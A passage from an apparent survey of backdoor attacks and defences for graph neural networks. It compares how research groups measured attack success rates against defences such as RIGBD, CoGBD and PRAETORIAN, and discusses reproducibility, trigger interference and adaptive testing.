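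Each group systematically varied the number of victims only for its own defence. For CoGBD, fewer victims could make an attack slightly harder to stop. On OGB-arxiv, the GTA attack had a success rate of 6.1% with 113 victims and at most 0.3% with 339 or more.

The one comparison for RIGBD comes from Yang and colleagues, who report that UGBA's ASR against it rose from 0.44% to 92.44% when they reduced the victims from 40 to 10 and "prune_thr" from 0.5 to 0.1. Because they changed both at once, we can't tell which one mattered. But their version of RIGBD did work at the higher values, so a broken implementation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

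RIGBD may be fragile when there are few victims. It takes the label of the highest-ranked node as the target label, so one unusual clean node at the top can make it choose the wrong class. Clean accuracy on PubMed fits this explanation. In Yang and colleagues' tests, RIGBD lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 to 6.5 points, as would happen if it trained the model against genuine labels. In Pan and colleagues' tests on the same graph, RIGBD's clean accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the undefended model's under the three subgraph attacks.

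Both papers report averages over five runs without standard deviations in their main tables, which can hide a defence that works in some runs and fails completely in others. For example, when PRAETORIAN used only its internal-correlation score, GTA's average ASR on Flickr was exactly 60.00%, which is the average if the attack succeeded completely in three runs and failed completely in two. RIGBD's 44.7% against the same attack might also combine runs in which it found the victims with runs in which it did not.

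### Attacks with the same name

Yang and colleagues offer another explanation for RIGBD's poor results. Some triggers have many redundant edges, so the backdoor keeps working when RIGBD drops a few of them. This could explain RIGBD's poor result against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, where the attack links each victim to all three trigger nodes. But on Cora, DPGBA uses only one such edge, and its ASR was still 75.5% with RIGBD.

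The explanation also fails for GTA on OGB-arxiv. According to the same paper, GTA and UGBA both use a single trigger node per victim there, yet RIGBD stopped UGBA completely and did not stop GTA at all. The paper is also inconsistent, because it describes RIGBD as reliable against large attacks and brittle against subtle ones, but then attributes the failure to high-intensity attacks.

The two groups' versions of GTA may have little in common. With 40 victims on Cora, Pan and colleagues' version left clean accuracy at 82.7%, about one point below a model trained on the clean graph. Yang and colleagues' version used only ten victims but lowered accuracy by almost eight points. Its triggers must have affected the model differently, even though both versions had an ASR of at least 97% without a defence.

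Pan and colleagues chose among four learning rates and four layer widths for their attacks and otherwise kept the official settings. Yang and colleagues tuned their attacks to be strong before applying any defence, but did not list the settings they ended up with. We therefore cannot tell from the published settings whether one paper tested RIGBD against a stronger version of GTA on OGB-arxiv than the other did.

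### Tuning the defence and using half of it

The groups also tuned the defences differently. Pan and colleagues searched over four parameters of CoGBD, with 8,910 possible combinations, but describe no comparable search for the competing defences. Yang and colleagues tuned every competing defence on validation data and say this was meant to favour those defences.

Some of the tuned defences still greatly reduced clean accuracy. Under GTA on OGB-arxiv, OD and Prune both reduced the ASR to 0%, but clean accuracy fell from 62.7% to about 39%. Pan and colleagues agree on the ASR but measured clean accuracy of 66% to 67% with either defence, so the groups disagree about whether the defended model is usable.

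Yang and colleagues applied OD and Prune only before training, although both can also filter the graph at test time. This may explain why OD left UGBA with an ASR of 57% on Cora, compared with 0% in the other paper. Ten victims have 30 trigger nodes in total, and OD's usual 3% quota would cover about 66 nodes, so OD could have deleted all the triggers before training. But because OD did not run again at test time, any trigger that still worked on the retrained model would reach it then.

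Skipping the test-time filter does not fully explain Prune's different scores. Against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, Prune left an ASR of 0.2% in one paper and 90.9% in the other, again with 565 victims each. When Zhang and colleagues trained a GCN on this graph without any triggers, DPGBA's triggers fooled it only 5.4% of the time. If Prune had cut off most triggers before training in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the ASR should have been close to that figure. Either most triggers stayed attached, or their triggers were far better at fooling a clean model.

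The two groups could separate the remaining causes by exchanging their poisoned graphs, including the triggers for the test nodes, and each running its own version of RIGBD on both graphs. If both versions failed on only one group's graph, the cause would be the attack, whereas if only one version failed on both graphs, the cause would be its code or settings.

### When triggers affect each other

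Both papers measure the ASR in the usual way, which has another problem. About 10% of the graph's nodes carry test triggers at the same time, and a trigger attached to a node's neighbour can also affect the node's prediction. A node with four neighbours, the average on Cora, has a 34% chance ($1-0.9^4$) of having at least one neighbour with a trigger. With 14 neighbours, roughly the average on OGB-arxiv, the chance is 77%.

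Chen and colleagues raised this objection in the paper on HGBA, the attack that links victims to one existing node. They attached triggers to single test nodes, then to batches ranging from 1% of the test set to all of it. They repeated the 1% test 100 times so that every node was tested, and averaged the results. In their examples, which used SBA-Gen and UGBA against two models on ACM, the ASR rose steadily with batch size in some cases and fell steadily in others. Chen and colleagues suggest that nearby triggers can reinforce each other or send conflicting signals.

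The effect is probably larger on heterogeneous graphs, where metapaths give a node many more neighbours. If 10% of all authors on DBLP carry triggers, an author who shares a conference with 500 others has about 50 neighbours with triggers.

Yang and colleagues' white-box test suggests that the effect can also be large on Cora. They trained a model on a clean graph and tested it on one that contained triggers. Its accuracy on clean nodes was 66%, compared with about 84% without triggers. The training data was not poisoned, so the drop presumably came from triggers attached to other test nodes. Some of the accuracy loss that researchers attribute to poisoning may therefore be caused by the test itself.

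Chen and colleagues' remedy is to test one node at a time, removing each trigger before attaching the next. On OGB-arxiv this would take about 17,000 runs instead of one, but each run needs to update only the nodes near the trigger. PRAETORIAN uses the same shortcut when it masks nodes, which cut its detection time on this graph to 5% of the original. Because the remedy measures the effect of a single trigger, the usual test, which attaches all the triggers at once, may be more realistic for a fraudster who activates hundreds of connected accounts together.

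The usual test also allows no changes between the time the attacker designs a trigger and the time the model processes it. Chen and colleagues added noise to the features of test nodes and their neighbours after generating the triggers. The ASRs of GTA and UGBA, whose triggers are tailored to those features, dropped considerably, while the ASR of SBA, which uses fixed triggers, fell little in most cases. Standard tests may therefore overstate how well tailored triggers work on networks where users often edit their profiles.

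### What an adaptive test requires

Even a perfectly reproducible ASR measures a defence only against the attack used in the test. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022) made this point about attacks that change a graph's edges to cause errors, rather than about backdoors. It tested seven popular defences against attacks designed specifically for them and found that most were little or no better than an undefended model. The paper also provided the altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but passing it does not show that a new defence is robust, because the graphs were not designed to defeat that defence.

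For backdoors, a full adaptive attack would solve

$$\max_{g}\ \mathrm{ASR}\big(D(G_g),\, g\big)$$

within limits on the number of victims, the size of the triggers and the loss of clean accuracy. Here $g$ is the trigger generator, $G_g$ the graph it poisons, and $D$ the entire defence, which takes a poisoned graph and returns a trained model. Attackers can rarely optimise this directly, because $D$ ranks nodes, applies cutoffs and trains a new model. They usually add a penalty for looking suspicious to the generator's loss instead. Against RIGBD, for example, the penalty could be the victims' prediction variance under random edge dropping. If such an attack fails, the defence may be strong, or the penalty may be a poor stand-in for $D$.

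The penalty also has to cover every signal the defence uses. In the adaptive tests of GraphNAD and DShield, the penalty in each attack left out part of the defence.

One way to check whether an attack is well optimised is to increase its budget. An attacker who may poison 80 nodes can choose to poison only 20, so the best possible attack never gets weaker as the budget grows. In PRAETORIAN's clean-label test, however, DPGBA's ASR without a defence was 71% with 20 victims and 62% with 80. The drop could be chance, or the attack may have been poorly optimised for the larger budget. Either way, the highest ASR in such a test is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

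### Who has tested what

The table lists each defence's result in its most demanding published test. "Partly" means the attacker targeted only some of the defence's signals or adjusted an existing attack by hand.

| Defence | Strongest attack faced | Did the attacker know the defence? | Who ran the test | ASR under the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | UGBA | Yes | The team behind both | 90–99% |
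| OD | DPGBA | Yes | The team behind both | 91–96% |
| TCF | Three recent attacks | Apparently not | Its own team | Usually below 5% |
| RIGBD | SPEAR | Knew of it, but did not train against it | CoGBD's team | 62–100% |
| CoGBD | SPEAR | No | Its own team | 0–7% |
| PRAETORIAN | One-node clean-label DPGBA | Partly | Its own team | Up to 18% |
| DShield | GB-FGSM | No | Its own team | Up to 36% |
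| DShield | AdaDA | Partly | Its own team | Up to 33% |
| GraphNAD | GTA with an attention loss | Partly | Its own team | Up to 8% |
| GNNGuard | UGBA | No | RGMoE's team | 98–99% |
| RGMoE | GTA, UGBA and DPGBA | No | Its own team | Up to 3% |
| MultiKD | UGBA and Opt-GDBA | No | Its own team | Below 10% |
| Randomised smoothing | SPEAR | No | CoGBD's team | 83–97% |
| Vote over a divided graph | Opt-GDBA | No | The team behind both | 0% |
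| QPCert | Any feature change within its limit | Yes, by proof | Not applicable | Certified predictions cannot change |
| RoHe | HGBA | No | HGBA's team | 89–100% |
| CSD | HeteroHBA | Yes | The team behind both | 88–98% |

TCF, CoGBD, PRAETORIAN, DShield, GraphNAD, RGMoE and MultiKD have the best experimental results, but their figures come only from the teams that developed them. The high ASRs all come from papers presenting a new attack or a rival defence.

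This pattern could arise because newer methods are better than the ones they are compared with, as UGBA was against Prune. It could also arise because researchers choose the settings, and they have more reason to keep tuning when their own method does badly than when a rival's does. RIGBD's averages of 5% and 65% show how much can depend on such choices. QPCert is the only defence in the table that doesn't depend on them, but its guarantee covers much smaller changes than most of these attacks make.
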